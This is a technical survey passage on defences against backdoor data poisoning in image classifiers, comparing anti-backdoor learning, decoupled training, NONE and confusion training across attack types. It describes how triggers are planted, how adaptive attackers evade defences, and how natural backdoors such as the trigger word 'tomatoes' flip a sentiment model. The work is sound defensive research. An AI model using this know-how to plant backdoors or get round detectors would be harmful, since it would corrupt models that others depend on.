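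Khaddaj and colleagues tested the detector on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives attack success rates for four of them and includes Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL), a 2021 method by Jin, Sun and Rinard that assumes training on poisoned samples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. The dirty-label poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set, as the paper defines them. The clean-label rates appear to be shares of the target class, since 10% of CIFAR-10 would be an entire class.

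| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 87.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Dirty-label, 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | not tested | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Clean-label with distortion, 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 46.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label without distortion, 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 44.1% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

Only the new detector kept the attack success rate below 4% in all eight attacks in the comparison. But ISPL did slightly better in six of them and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the new detector. The strongest-feature approach had an advantage only in clean-label attacks without distortion. In those attacks the poisoned images are ordinary members of their class apart from the trigger, so training on them can help with clean images, contrary to ISPL's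 assumption.

SPECTRE's poor results conflict with those of Hayase and colleagues, who had found all the poison in similar clean-label attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues used the published SPECTRE code but a different, smaller network, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

The detector also requires a huge amount of computation, since each experiment used 100,000 trained models. This was possible because one small network took about 40 seconds to train, and 16 graphics processors could finish the whole set in roughly a day. If a model takes a day to train, training 100,000 of them one after another would take 274 years.

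### What the argument rules out

The argument rules out a detector that could find any backdoor in any data set from the data alone. It relies mainly on examples, and Khaddaj and colleagues do not calculate how often practical attacks resemble natural features. Many attacks do not resemble them. For example, a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" is suspicious to anyone who knows what a stop sign is.

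Such knowledge comes from outside the training data, and the argument does not rule out using it. A clean reference set might show that cats rarely wear hats, and records of where the images came from might show that one contributor supplied every picture of a cat in a hat. Neither would help with the tennis ball, since there is no poison to remove and deleting every picture of a tennis ball would delete the class.

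The strongest-feature assumption does not remove the ambiguity either. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the detector may remove useful images and leave the backdoor in place. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the feature an attacker could most easily use to manipulate the model. But a defender who wants to keep genuine rare features and remove planted ones still needs a way to distinguish them.

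The argument also concerns detection only, so it does not rule out poison suppression.

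## Training procedures that keep a backdoor from forming, 2021 to 2022

In 2021 and 2022, researchers proposed three forms of poison suppression. Unlike DP-SGD, which limits the influence of every sample, they use differences between a backdoor and an ordinary task. Anti-backdoor learning uses the speed at which a network learns the trigger. Decoupled training withholds the labels while the network learns to represent images. NONE looks for neurons that behave almost linearly. All three also do some screening by picking out suspicious samples.

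### Learning speed as a warning sign

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) looked for poison among the samples with a low loss. Du and colleagues had looked among those with a high loss, which works only if the network has not learned the trigger. Li's team poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images during ordinary training. In all nine cases, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs. The loss on poisoned images fell faster when the attack was stronger.

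A model takes many epochs to learn the difficult images in a clean data set, but it learns a trigger quickly because the trigger is a single easy clue. An attacker could make the trigger harder to learn, but would then have to use more poisoned samples or accept a less reliable backdoor.

Removing the images with the lowest loss is not enough. When Li and colleagues tried this after 20 epochs on a simple patch attack, only 26% of the images they picked were poisoned, because by then the network had also learned many easy clean images. Filtering earlier would miss the poisoned images that take longer to learn, and some attacks need only 50 or 100 images to succeed.

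Their solution is to stop the loss on clean images from falling too far. Let $\ell$ be the ordinary loss on a sample and $\gamma$ a threshold, which they set to 0.5. For the first 20 epochs, the trainer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{isolate}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot \ell\right]$$

An image with a loss of 2 contributes to training as usual. If its loss drops below 0.5, the sign becomes negative and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images therefore tend to hover around a loss of 0.5, where the network gives the image's label a probability of about 61%. Li and colleagues suggest that the loss on poisoned images drops too fast for the threshold to hold it. They have no proof of this, but the threshold made a large difference in their measurements. The table shows how many of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were poisoned in the patch attack.

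| Data set | Without the threshold | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 21% | 100% |

### Unlearning the trigger

On CIFAR-10, the isolated 1% is 500 images, at most a tenth of the poison in a 10% attack. Deleting them achieves nothing. When Li and colleagues did so and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate was still 100%. They use the isolated images to unlearn the backdoor instead, by minimising

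$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell]$$

Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on the isolated images, a technique called gradient ascent. In a dirty-label attack, these images show many different objects but share the trigger and the target label. The easiest way to raise the loss on all of them is to stop the trigger from producing that label, which also undoes the effect of the poisoned images still in the training set.

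The full schedule has 100 epochs:

1. Train for 20 epochs with the isolation loss, then set aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
2. Train for 60 epochs on the whole training set in the ordinary way, to recover clean accuracy.
3. Train for 20 epochs with the unlearning loss, at a very low learning rate.

The network therefore has a backdoor for most of this time and loses it only at the end. The low learning rate matters because the formula sets no upper limit on the loss for the isolated images.

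*Trap and Replace* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) later compared its own method with anti-backdoor learning on a partly different set of attacks. Its method confines the backdoor to the last few layers of the network, then retrains those layers on a clean reference set. Later methods, such as *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), also divide the network so that one part absorbs the backdoor. The table compares the averages for anti-backdoor learning in *Trap and Replace* with the earlier ones. Both teams poisoned 10% of the whole training set.

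| Data set | Tested by | Attacks | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | 10 | 97.7%, 7.7% | 83.6%, 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | *Trap and Replace* | 10 | 98.0%, 10.3% | 88.5%, 77.6% |
| GTSRB | Li and colleagues | 5 | 99.4%, 7.3% | 96.8%, 95.3% |
| GTSRB | *Trap and Replace* | 9 | 97.9%, 23.3% | 96.4%, 93.2% |
| ImageNet subset | Li and colleagues | 4 | 99.6%, 6.0% | 85.5%, 86.9% |
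| ImageNet subset | *Trap and Replace* | 4 | 96.2%, 9.9% | 74.5%, 70.8% |

The two teams' results differ most on clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues trained their undefended networks without data augmentation, because augmentation weakens the attacks, but used it in the second stage of their own method. This probably explains why the defence appears to improve clean accuracy in their results. In the *Trap and Replace* tests, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points.

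The averages also hide some failures. In the *Trap and Replace* experiments on GTSRB, one invisible trigger still worked 100% of the time after anti-backdoor learning. A faint striped pattern worked 66.8% of the time, although Li and colleagues had reduced the same kind of attack to 5.1% on the same data set and type of network. *Trap and Replace* describes anti-backdoor learning as needing careful tuning, which may explain part of the difference.

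Some triggers were also difficult for Li and colleagues' defence. On CIFAR-10, a trigger that mixes features of two ordinary classes still worked 29.8% of the time, one that varies from image to image worked 18.5% of the time, and a pattern blended into the whole picture worked 16.2% of the time. They suspect blended patterns are difficult because they look too much like natural features of clean images.

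Anti-backdoor learning isolates only 1% of the training data, but it weakened attacks that poisoned far more. With half of the training set poisoned, it reduced the success rate of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. With 70% poisoned, it still stopped the simple patch attack, but two of the others succeeded more than 60% of the time. The method always unlearns 1% of the data, poisoned or not. When the data was clean, this reduced accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

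### Learning from images before labels

A network cannot quickly learn to connect a trigger with a label unless it sees the label. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore withholds the labels until the network has learned to represent the images.

"Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process" (2022) compares the representations that two kinds of training produce on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. After ordinary training, the poisoned images formed their own cluster. After self-supervised training, which uses no labels, they lay among clean images of the same kind of object. Similarly, a stop sign with a sticker would end up near other stop signs, even if it were labelled "speed limit".

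The method has three stages:

1. Remove all the labels and train the main body of the network with self-supervised learning.
2. Freeze the main body, restore the labels and train only the final layers on the whole data set. Keep the labels of the half of the samples with the lowest loss.
3. Remove the labels of the other half and train the whole network on both halves, with a method that can learn from labelled and unlabelled images together. Choose the credible half again after every epoch.

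For the first stage, Huang and colleagues use SimCLR, a common self-supervised method. It makes two altered copies of every image by random cropping, flipping, colour changes and blurring, then trains the network to recognise which copies belong together. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the representations of two copies of one image, the loss for that pair is

$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

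Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. The loss is small if the two copies have representations that are similar to each other and different from those of the copies of other images.

This formula doesn't include the target class, so nothing pulls a stop sign with a sticker towards the speed-limit signs. The sticker is also a poor clue for matching copies, because other images have the same sticker and cropping or blurring often damages it.

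In the second stage, most poisoned samples in a dirty-label attack look like ordinary mislabelled data. The final layers receive a representation typical of a stop sign with the label "speed limit". That label conflicts with what they learn from thousands of clean stop signs, so the loss on the sample stays high. Huang and colleagues increase the difference in loss between poisoned and clean samples by using symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for data with wrong labels.

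They only need a credible half of the training set that contains almost no poison, so they don't try to find every poisoned sample and can discard many correctly labelled ones. With 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the 25,000 images they kept included 8 poisoned images when the attack used a patch trigger, 6 with a blended trigger and 38 with a warping trigger.

The next table gives the results. The ImageNet subset has 30 classes. The dirty-label attacks poisoned 5% of the whole training set, and the clean-label attacks poisoned 25% of the target class. In the clean-label attacks, the attacker distorted the images before adding the trigger.

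| Attack | Data set | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | CIFAR-10 | 100%, 1.0% | 94.9%, 92.4% |
| Blended pattern | CIFAR-10 | 98.3%, 1.7% | 94.1%, 92.2% |
| Warping | CIFAR-10 | 98.6%, 0.4% | 94.3%, 91.2% |
| Clean-label, weaker distortion | CIFAR-10 | 99.3%, 0.01% | 94.9%, 89.7% |
| Clean-label, stronger distortion | CIFAR-10 | 99.2%, 0.3% | 94.8%, 91.5% |
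| Patch | ImageNet subset | 90.5%, 0.3% | 80.2%, 81.0% |
| Blended pattern | ImageNet subset | 95.6%, 0.2% | 82.1%, 81.6% |
| Warping | ImageNet subset | 96.2%, 0.3% | 81.0%, 82.1% |

Huang and colleagues write that clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in the dirty-label attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it fell by as much as 3.1 points. They also tested DP-SGD, which did far worse. When it clipped gradients but added no noise, the CIFAR-10 patch attack succeeded every time.

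Most of the protection comes from withholding the labels. When Huang and colleagues trained the main body with labels and left the other stages unchanged, the four CIFAR-10 attacks they tested succeeded at least 98% of the time. When they trained it without labels but stopped after the second stage, the attacks succeeded 5% to 7% of the time, and clean accuracy was about 82%. The third stage mainly restores the lost accuracy.

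### When removing labels does not help

The explanation based on wrong labels does not cover clean-label attacks. Huang and colleagues found that the poisoned images in these attacks were scattered, although one would expect them to lie among clean images of the target class with or without labels. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's distortion, which makes a network treat an image as a member of another class, even if people cannot see the difference. Wang and colleagues found that decoupled training also reduced the success rate of a clean-label attack that adds a faint striped pattern, from 99.1% to 1.5%. Distortion would not explain this result, because this attack does not distort images in that way. Perhaps the striped pattern has little influence on representations learned without labels.

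Huang and colleagues keep half of the labels by default and warn that a much larger credible set could contain enough poisoned samples to recreate the backdoor in the third stage. The defender can safely keep fewer labels when more of the data is poisoned. At the default setting, the defence still worked with 20% of the whole training set poisoned.

A more fundamental problem is that an attacker can target label-free training itself, as *Trap and Replace* points out. In one attack published in 2021, the attacker puts the trigger only on unlabelled pictures of one class. The network can then use the trigger to match copies of those pictures, and learns to represent the trigger as a feature of that class. Huang and colleagues exclude attacks on self-supervised learning, saying the attacker would need to control more than the data, but this attack needs only poisoned images.

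Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about their defence. This attacker had the entire clean data set, trained a similar network without labels, and searched for a trigger that would make poisoned images cluster in that network. The trigger could cover the whole image. The attack worked 99.7% of the time on an undefended network and 1.0% of the time with decoupled training. They think the trigger lost its effect because it was designed for the attacker's network, and the defender trained a new one from different random weights. They did not test a trigger designed to work on many networks.

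Decoupled training is also slow. Huang and colleagues estimate that its three stages require roughly 4, 0.6 and 2 times the computation of ordinary training. Wang and colleagues timed the method on CIFAR-10 and found that it took about 6.6 times as long as ordinary training.

### Triggers as planes

Wang and colleagues, who included DP-SGD in their comparison, looked for a property of backdoors that does not depend on how fast a network learns them. Their method, NONE (from "non-linearity"), is based on a geometric observation.

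Suppose an input is three numbers, $(x, y, z)$, and the trigger sets the third to 0.9. Stamping the trigger on $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$ gives $(0.2, 0.7, 0.9)$, and stamping it on $(0.8, 0.3, 0.5)$ gives $(0.8, 0.3, 0.9)$. The trigger moves every input to the plane $z = 0.9$, so it always works if the model gives the target label everywhere on that plane. If a model gives the same label everywhere on such a plane, an attacker can use the pattern as a trigger even if nobody planted it.

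The same is true of images. Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 for the values the trigger replaces and 0 elsewhere, and let $t$ contain the trigger's own values. Stamping the trigger on $x$ gives

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot t$$

Let $A$ be the diagonal matrix with $m$ on its diagonal, and let $b = At$. The triggered inputs are then exactly the points where

$$Ax = b$$

To see why, we can write the stamped image as $\tilde{x} = (I-A)x + At$. Because $m$ contains only zeros and ones, $A^2 = A$, so multiplying by $A$ removes the first term and leaves $A\tilde{x} = At = b$. Conversely, if $x$ already satisfies $Ax = b$, stamping it changes nothing, so $x$ is a triggered input.

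Wang and colleagues call this set a hyperplane, but strictly, a hyperplane fixes only one value. A 3-by-3 colour patch on a CIFAR-10 image fixes 27 of the 3,072 values and leaves 3,045 free, so the set is a flat surface with fewer dimensions than a hyperplane.

Their theorem assumes that the attack is complete, meaning every triggered input gets the target label, and precise, meaning no other trigger works. According to the theorem, this surface is then the only region where the backdoor operates.

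The assumptions contradict each other if taken literally. A larger patch that contains the original trigger also moves every input onto the surface, so a complete backdoor always has other working triggers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real backdoors are neither complete nor precise. In a small two-dimensional example, they show that the region gets closer to the ideal flat shape as the poisoning rate rises.

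Only the part of the result describing the shape of the set of triggered inputs still holds, because it follows directly from the definition of a patch. It does not apply to every kind of trigger. For example, blending 10% of a cartoon into every picture maps the space of all possible pictures to a slightly smaller copy of itself, not onto a plane. The theorem also does not cover individual neurons, which NONE examines.

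### From planes to neurons

The connection between the two is based on observation. The neurons in most image classifiers use the function $\text{ReLU}(a) = \max(0, a)$, which has one straight piece for negative inputs and another for positive inputs. A neuron whose input is always positive uses only the second piece, so it behaves like a linear function. Wang and colleagues argue that a network needs such neurons to form a flat region.

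To test this, they trained a network with a method that confines the backdoor to known neurons. When an image contained the trigger, the inputs to these neurons were mostly positive. They found no such pattern for clean images or in a clean network. NONE uses this in a loop:

1. Train the network on the current data and record every neuron's value, before ReLU, for every training sample.
2. Mark the neurons that are positive on nearly all samples. The threshold is 95%.
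3. For each marked neuron, split the samples into a group with low values and a group with high values, choosing the split that makes the groups compact and far apart.
4. Calculate the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the low group. Remove a sample from the high group if its value $a$ is too far away, that is, if $|a-\mu|/\sigma \ge \lambda$.
5. Reset the marked neurons to new random weights and continue training on the remaining data.

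The second step does not quite follow from the observation behind it. If 5% of the training set is poisoned, a neuron that is positive only when the trigger is present will be positive on about 5% of the samples, far below 95%. In their detailed experiments, Wang and colleagues instead reset the 3% of neurons in each layer that were positive most often. They chose 3% partly by looking at the attack success rate, which a real defender could not measure. However, resetting more neurons did not change that rate much.

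NONE identified poisoned CIFAR-10 samples with at least 98.8% precision and recall in patch and clean-label attacks on three types of network. Its success may therefore be due as much to this screening as to resetting neurons.

### NONE's results

Wang and colleagues compared NONE with other defences in 28 experiments. These covered patch attacks with one or several target labels, two kinds of clean-label attack, and several data sets and networks. One of the other defences, neural attention distillation, uses clean data to repair a model after training.

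| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 93.34% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 68.60% |
| Activation clustering | 45.45% |
| Neural attention distillation | 34.08% |
| DP-SGD | 30.32% |
| NONE | 1.91% |

According to the paper's abstract, the average attack success rate is 54.83 times lower than without a defence, but the averages in the table give a ratio of about 49.

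NONE also did well outside these 28 experiments. On an ImageNet subset with 200 classes, it reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 2.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.5%. Against six attacks on CIFAR-10, it had higher clean accuracy than decoupled training every time and a lower attack success rate in five. NONE added only about 9% to training time.

Some of these attacks used blended, striped or warping triggers, which don't fit the theorem. The NONE method reduced all of their success rates to about 1%, so it seems to work against more kinds of trigger than the theory covers.

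Large patches fit the theorem as well as small ones do. The table shows the results for different trigger sizes on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels.

| Trigger size in pixels | Share of the image | Attack success rate with NONE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 1% | 1.07% |
| 7 by 7 | 5% | 1.53% |
| 9 by 9 | 8% | 5.18% |
| 15 by 15 | 22% | 32.27% |
| 20 by 20 | 39% | 99.82% |

Wang and colleagues consider such large triggers impractical, since anyone looking at the images would notice them. This is reasonable if someone does look, but people often use automatic defences because they have too many images to check by hand.

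NONE can also reduce accuracy when the training data is clean. The loss was at most 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and between 4.2 and 5.4 points on ImageNet-10, depending on the network. Resetting neurons and removing samples may do more damage on ImageNet-10 because it has fewer than 10,000 images, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues report no error bars, as they state in the paper's checklist. The gap between 1.91% and 45.45% is too large to come from random starting weights, but a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two defences means little.

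Wang and colleagues tested NONE against one attacker who tried to evade it. This attacker controlled the first round of training and penalised differences between the activations of clean and triggered images. The backdoor then survived NONE between 68% and 95% of the time, depending on the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues considered it almost impossible for an attacker who can only poison data to achieve the same effect, but they did not test this.

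### Backdoors with several target labels

Anti-backdoor learning performs far worse in the comparison than in the tests by Li and colleagues and in *Trap and Replace*. Wang and colleagues object that the method depends on the network learning the backdoor quickly, which an attacker can prevent by using several target labels. In their version of this attack, the network is trained to give a triggered image the label after its true one. Because the network has to recognise the object first, it cannot learn the backdoor much faster than the ordinary task.

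The results on ResNet18 support the objection. The table shows attack success rates after each defence and, for the attack with several targets, also without any defence.

| Data set | One target: anti-backdoor learning | One target: NONE | Several targets: no defence | Several targets: anti-backdoor learning | Several targets: NONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.04% | 0.37% | 99.49% | 98.81% | 0.20% |
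| CIFAR-10 | 1.66% | 1.07% | 92.00% | 83.48% | 1.04% |
| GTSRB | 0.93% | 0.76% | 97.40% | 93.93% | 0.91% |
| ImageNet-10 | 6.83% | 0.08% | 59.75% | 50.52% | 6.55% |

Changing the target labels was enough to defeat anti-backdoor learning on the same network and data. It is less clear whether slow learning is the reason, because the three attacks that networks learned most slowly in Li and colleagues' experiments were among those the defence handled best, with attack success rates below 0.1% on CIFAR-10. The defence apparently can work even when the network takes more than two epochs to learn the backdoor, as long as it learns the backdoor before most of the clean data.

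The unlearning stage is another possible explanation. Li and colleagues say that this stage relies on a single target class. On GTSRB, the isolated 1% is about 390 images. Even if all of them were poisoned, an attack on all 43 classes would leave only about nine for each target label, and the network would have to unlearn 43 different rules from them. Wang and colleagues do not distinguish between the two explanations, which they could have done, for example, by measuring how many of the isolated images were poisoned.

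Their objection also does not explain all of the 68.60% average. Anti-backdoor learning mostly failed on two other types of network, NiN and VGG, even against a simple patch with one target. For instance, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with VGG16 was 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest that these networks learn the trigger more slowly, but they used the default settings from Li and colleagues' code, and better settings might have helped.

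Activation clustering worked much better against attacks with several target classes than against attacks with one. On ResNet18, it reduced the attack success rate to 5.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on GTSRB with several targets, compared with 57.4% and 98.6% with one. This is probably because several targets spread the poisoned images across classes, so they are only a small minority of each. With one target and 5% of the whole training set poisoned, poisoned images make up about a third of the target class in CIFAR-10 and more than half of a typical class in GTSRB.

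NONE is also more sensitive to its settings when an attack has several targets. By default, it looks for poisoned samples using only the 10% of neurons in each layer that seem most suspicious. When Wang and colleagues raised this to 30%, the attack with several targets succeeded 41% of the time on CIFAR-10, while the success rate of the attack with one target stayed at about 1%.

### Natural backdoors

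A natural backdoor is a trigger, like Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball, that works on a model trained normally on clean data. To find one, an attacker uses a trained model and a few sample inputs to search for a small pattern that makes the model give many of those inputs the same wrong label.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, which shares two authors with the NONE paper, reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. In a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the network give the target label to 93.8% of the validation images. In a sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed the answer for 90% of the test samples.

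The training data appear to be the main cause. When the researchers searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, most of them also worked more than 70% of the time on networks with other designs. The networks had probably learned the same superficial features from the same images.

Anti-backdoor learning and decoupled training did little against natural backdoors. On two CIFAR-10 networks, natural triggers worked 79.8% of the time on average after ordinary training, 79.3% after anti-backdoor learning and 78.0% after decoupled training. NONE resets suspicious neurons wherever they come from, so it can be used even when no attacker has planted a backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested NONE with natural triggers covering 2% to 12% of the image. The next table includes TrojAI, a collection of artificial traffic signs on photographs of roads.

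| Data set and network | Ordinary training | NONE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 87.6% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 71.9% | 37.5% |
| TrojAI, VGG11 | 72.1% | 56.7% |
| TrojAI, ResNet18 | 54.3% | 35.0% |

On average, NONE reduced the attacks' success rate by a factor of 1.75, and the triggers still worked on at least a third of the images. In another comparison, the VGG16 network trained with NONE had a clean accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 90.8% after ordinary training. The same type of network had an accuracy of 89.6% in the earlier test on clean data, so the better protection may have required more aggressive settings.

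Another option is to search for natural triggers and train the finished model to ignore them. In one CIFAR-10 experiment in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, this reduced the success rate of patch triggers from 95.0% to 26.9% and lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points. Triggers that replace half of the picture with part of another picture still worked every time.

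## Using control of training to expose poisoned samples, 2023 to 2026

Most of the filters described so far train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way, then look for traces of the poison in the network. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Xiangyu Qi, Tinghao Xie and colleagues call this a post-hoc workflow and argue that it wastes the defender's "home field" advantage. Attackers cannot interfere after handing over the data, while the defender can train any network in any way.

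A network used for detection has to respond differently to poisoned and clean samples, but it doesn't have to classify them accurately. An ordinarily trained network may not respond differently to the two, particularly if few samples are poisoned or the attacker has designed the poison to blend in after ordinary training.

Qi and colleagues describe a detector as a measurement $\phi$, which depends on a trained network $\theta$, and a rule $\xi$ that turns the measurement into a verdict. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the ordinary training procedure and $\tilde{D}$ the suspect data, a post-hoc defender looks for the rule with the highest recall, while keeping the false positive rate (the share of clean samples removed) below a limit $\epsilon$:

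$$\max_{\xi}\ \text{recall}(\phi,\theta,\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FPR}(\phi,\theta,\xi)\le\epsilon, \quad \theta=\mathcal{A}(\tilde{D})$$

A proactive defender chooses the training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ as well as $\xi$. The best achievable result is no worse than when choosing $\xi$ alone, because ordinary training is still an option. The same is true of any extra choice, so this doesn't show that a better training procedure exists or how to find one. The case for the approach depends on how well particular methods work. Anti-backdoor learning had already taken a step in this direction in 2021, using a threshold to stop the loss on clean images from falling too far.

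### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues' own method, confusion training, tries to erase what a network has learned about ordinary images while preserving its response to the trigger. It needs a clean reference set, whose images the defender randomly mislabels.

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way, so that it learns the classes and any backdoor.
2. Continue training for 6,000 steps. Each step uses one batch of suspect samples with their existing labels and one batch of reference images with wrong labels, which carry much more weight.
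3. Rank all the suspect samples by their loss and keep the half with the lowest loss. Repeat the first two steps with a new network trained on that half. After later rounds, keep the lowest 20%, 4%, 2% and 1%, for six rounds in total.
4. Use the last network to look for classes whose samples form two distinct groups, those the network still fits and those it does not.
5. In those classes, remove every sample for which the network predicts the existing label.

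If $x$ and $y$ are the suspect samples and their labels, $x'$ the reference images and $y^*$ their wrong labels, the loss in the second step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\ell(f(x),\,y) + (\lambda-1)\,\ell(f(x'),\,y^*)}{\lambda}$$

Qi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 20, so the wrong labels have 95% of the weight.

The wrong labels change at every step because the network could memorise fixed ones along with the suspect data, and would then fit every sample. They are chosen at random from all classes except the correct one, which pushes the network's agreement with clean labels below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The defender doesn't have to label the reference images by hand, because the ordinary network from the first step can predict their labels well enough.

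Suppose a data set has only three classes (stop, speed-limit and warning signs), in the same proportions in the suspect and reference batches. Plain stop signs appear in both. In the suspect data they are labelled "stop", with a weight of 1. In the reference set they are labelled "speed limit" half the time and "warning" the other half, which gives each of those labels a weight of 9.5. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is lowest when the network's probabilities match each label's share of the total weight, so "stop" gets $1/20$, or 5%. A stop sign with a sticker appears only in the suspect data, always with the same label, so the network can learn that label without interference from the reference set.

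| Image and its label in the suspect data | Weight of each label in training | Probability of the existing label | Loss | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, "stop" | stop 1, speed limit 9.5, warning 9.5 | 5% | 3.0 | No |
| Speed-limit sign, "speed limit" | speed limit 1, stop 9.5, warning 9.5 | 5% | 3.0 | No |
| Stop sign with sticker, "speed limit" | speed limit 1 | 100% | 0 | Yes |
| Speed-limit sign with sticker, "speed limit" | speed limit 1 | 100% | 0 | Yes |

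The last row is a clean-label attack. Its correct label doesn't protect it, because the reference set contains no stickers.

Qi and colleagues also analyse a simplified version with two classes and a linear model. Each class has its own set of input values that are higher than average, and the trigger raises a third set that no clean sample uses. Flipping the reference labels cancels what the model has learned about the first two sets but not what it has learned about the third. They show that after some number of steps, both the share of poisoned samples missed and the share of clean samples removed are exponentially small. The result doesn't give this number, and it assumes the trigger shares nothing with ordinary features. Qi and colleagues say it guarantees nothing about deep networks.

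### How well confusion training works

The main experiments used ResNet18 and covered 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, with three runs each. Qi and colleagues tried to use as little poison as each attack needed. For most attacks on CIFAR-10, this was 0.3% of the whole training set, or 150 images. The table shows seven of the attacks.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Poisoned share of the whole set | Recall | Clean images removed | Attack success rate, before and after |
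|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.3% | 100% | 1.0% | 100%, 0.8% |
| Blended pattern | 0.3% | 100% | 1.6% | 93.5%, 1.6% |
| Clean-label with distortion | 0.3% | 100% | 0.7% | 99.8%, 0.9% |
| Warping | 5% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 93.9%, 1.0% |
| Trigger for one source class | 0.3% | 100% | 1.5% | 99.6%, 1.2% |
| Adaptive patch | 0.3% | 96.0% | 2.8% | 100%, 1.4% |
| Adaptive blended pattern | 0.3% | 96.2% | 3.5% | 84.8%, 2.2% |

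SCAn entirely missed the two adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also adds the trigger to some images without changing their labels, making the trigger a less reliable clue. Confusion training found at least 94% of the poisoned samples in every experiment on the two data sets, and no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time after retraining.

Most of the images it removes are clean. In the adaptive blended attack, it removed about 144 poisoned images and 1,745 clean ones, a precision of roughly 8%. Losing so few of the 50,000 training images does little harm here. Clean accuracy after retraining was at least 92.4% on the poisoned CIFAR-10 sets, and it fell from 94.1% to 92.2% on unpoisoned data.

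The method also worked on the full ImageNet training set, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. With 1% of the set poisoned, it found at least 99.5% of the poison in three attacks, removed 0.1% of the clean images and left clean accuracy unchanged. Qi and colleagues suggest that a larger and harder data set makes clean samples harder for the network to memorise. They then trained a vision transformer, a much bigger network of a different type, on the data that ResNet18 had screened. The attacks never succeeded, and clean accuracy was about 81%. A defender can therefore sometimes screen data with a small network before training a larger one.

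In a test on 600,000 malware and ordinary program files, confusion training found at least 99.8% of the poisoned files in two attacks, but also removed 3% of the clean files. The attack success rates fell from 84.0% and 62.1% to zero.

### The reference set and other limits

The default reference set for CIFAR-10 has 2,000 images, or 4% of the training set. For ImageNet and the malware data it has 5,000 samples, less than 1%. Qi and colleagues also tried a reference set of 250 images on CIFAR-10. Recall fell to 84.3% in the adaptive patch attack but stayed above 92% in the others, and no attack succeeded more than 5.2% of the time after retraining. False alarms rose sharply, to as much as 21.4% of the clean images. The method removed 12.5% of the data even when none of it was poisoned.

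The road-sign example suggests why. If the reference set has no snow-covered stop signs, nothing in it counters the label of a genuine one in the suspect data, just as nothing counters the label of the sign with the sticker. A small reference set misses more of these variations. Qi and colleagues drew their reference images at random from the test set, so the images closely resembled the training data. A defender who photographs new signs in one town might get more false alarms from a set of the same size.

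The method gave stable results with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121. Qi and colleagues think it needs a network that is easy to train. Screening takes about twice as much computation as one ordinary training run. On one graphics processor, screening CIFAR-10 took 150 minutes, compared with 77 minutes for spectral signatures. Neither figure includes the final training.

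In the same tests, some earlier training-time defences did much worse than their own papers reported. After decoupled training, a clean-label attack still worked 89.8% of the time. After NONE, a blended-pattern attack worked 89.0% of the time and a warping attack 91.5%. The smaller amounts of poison may explain some of this, but the warping attack poisoned 5% of the whole set. It also included warped images with correct labels, which may have made it harder for NONE to detect.

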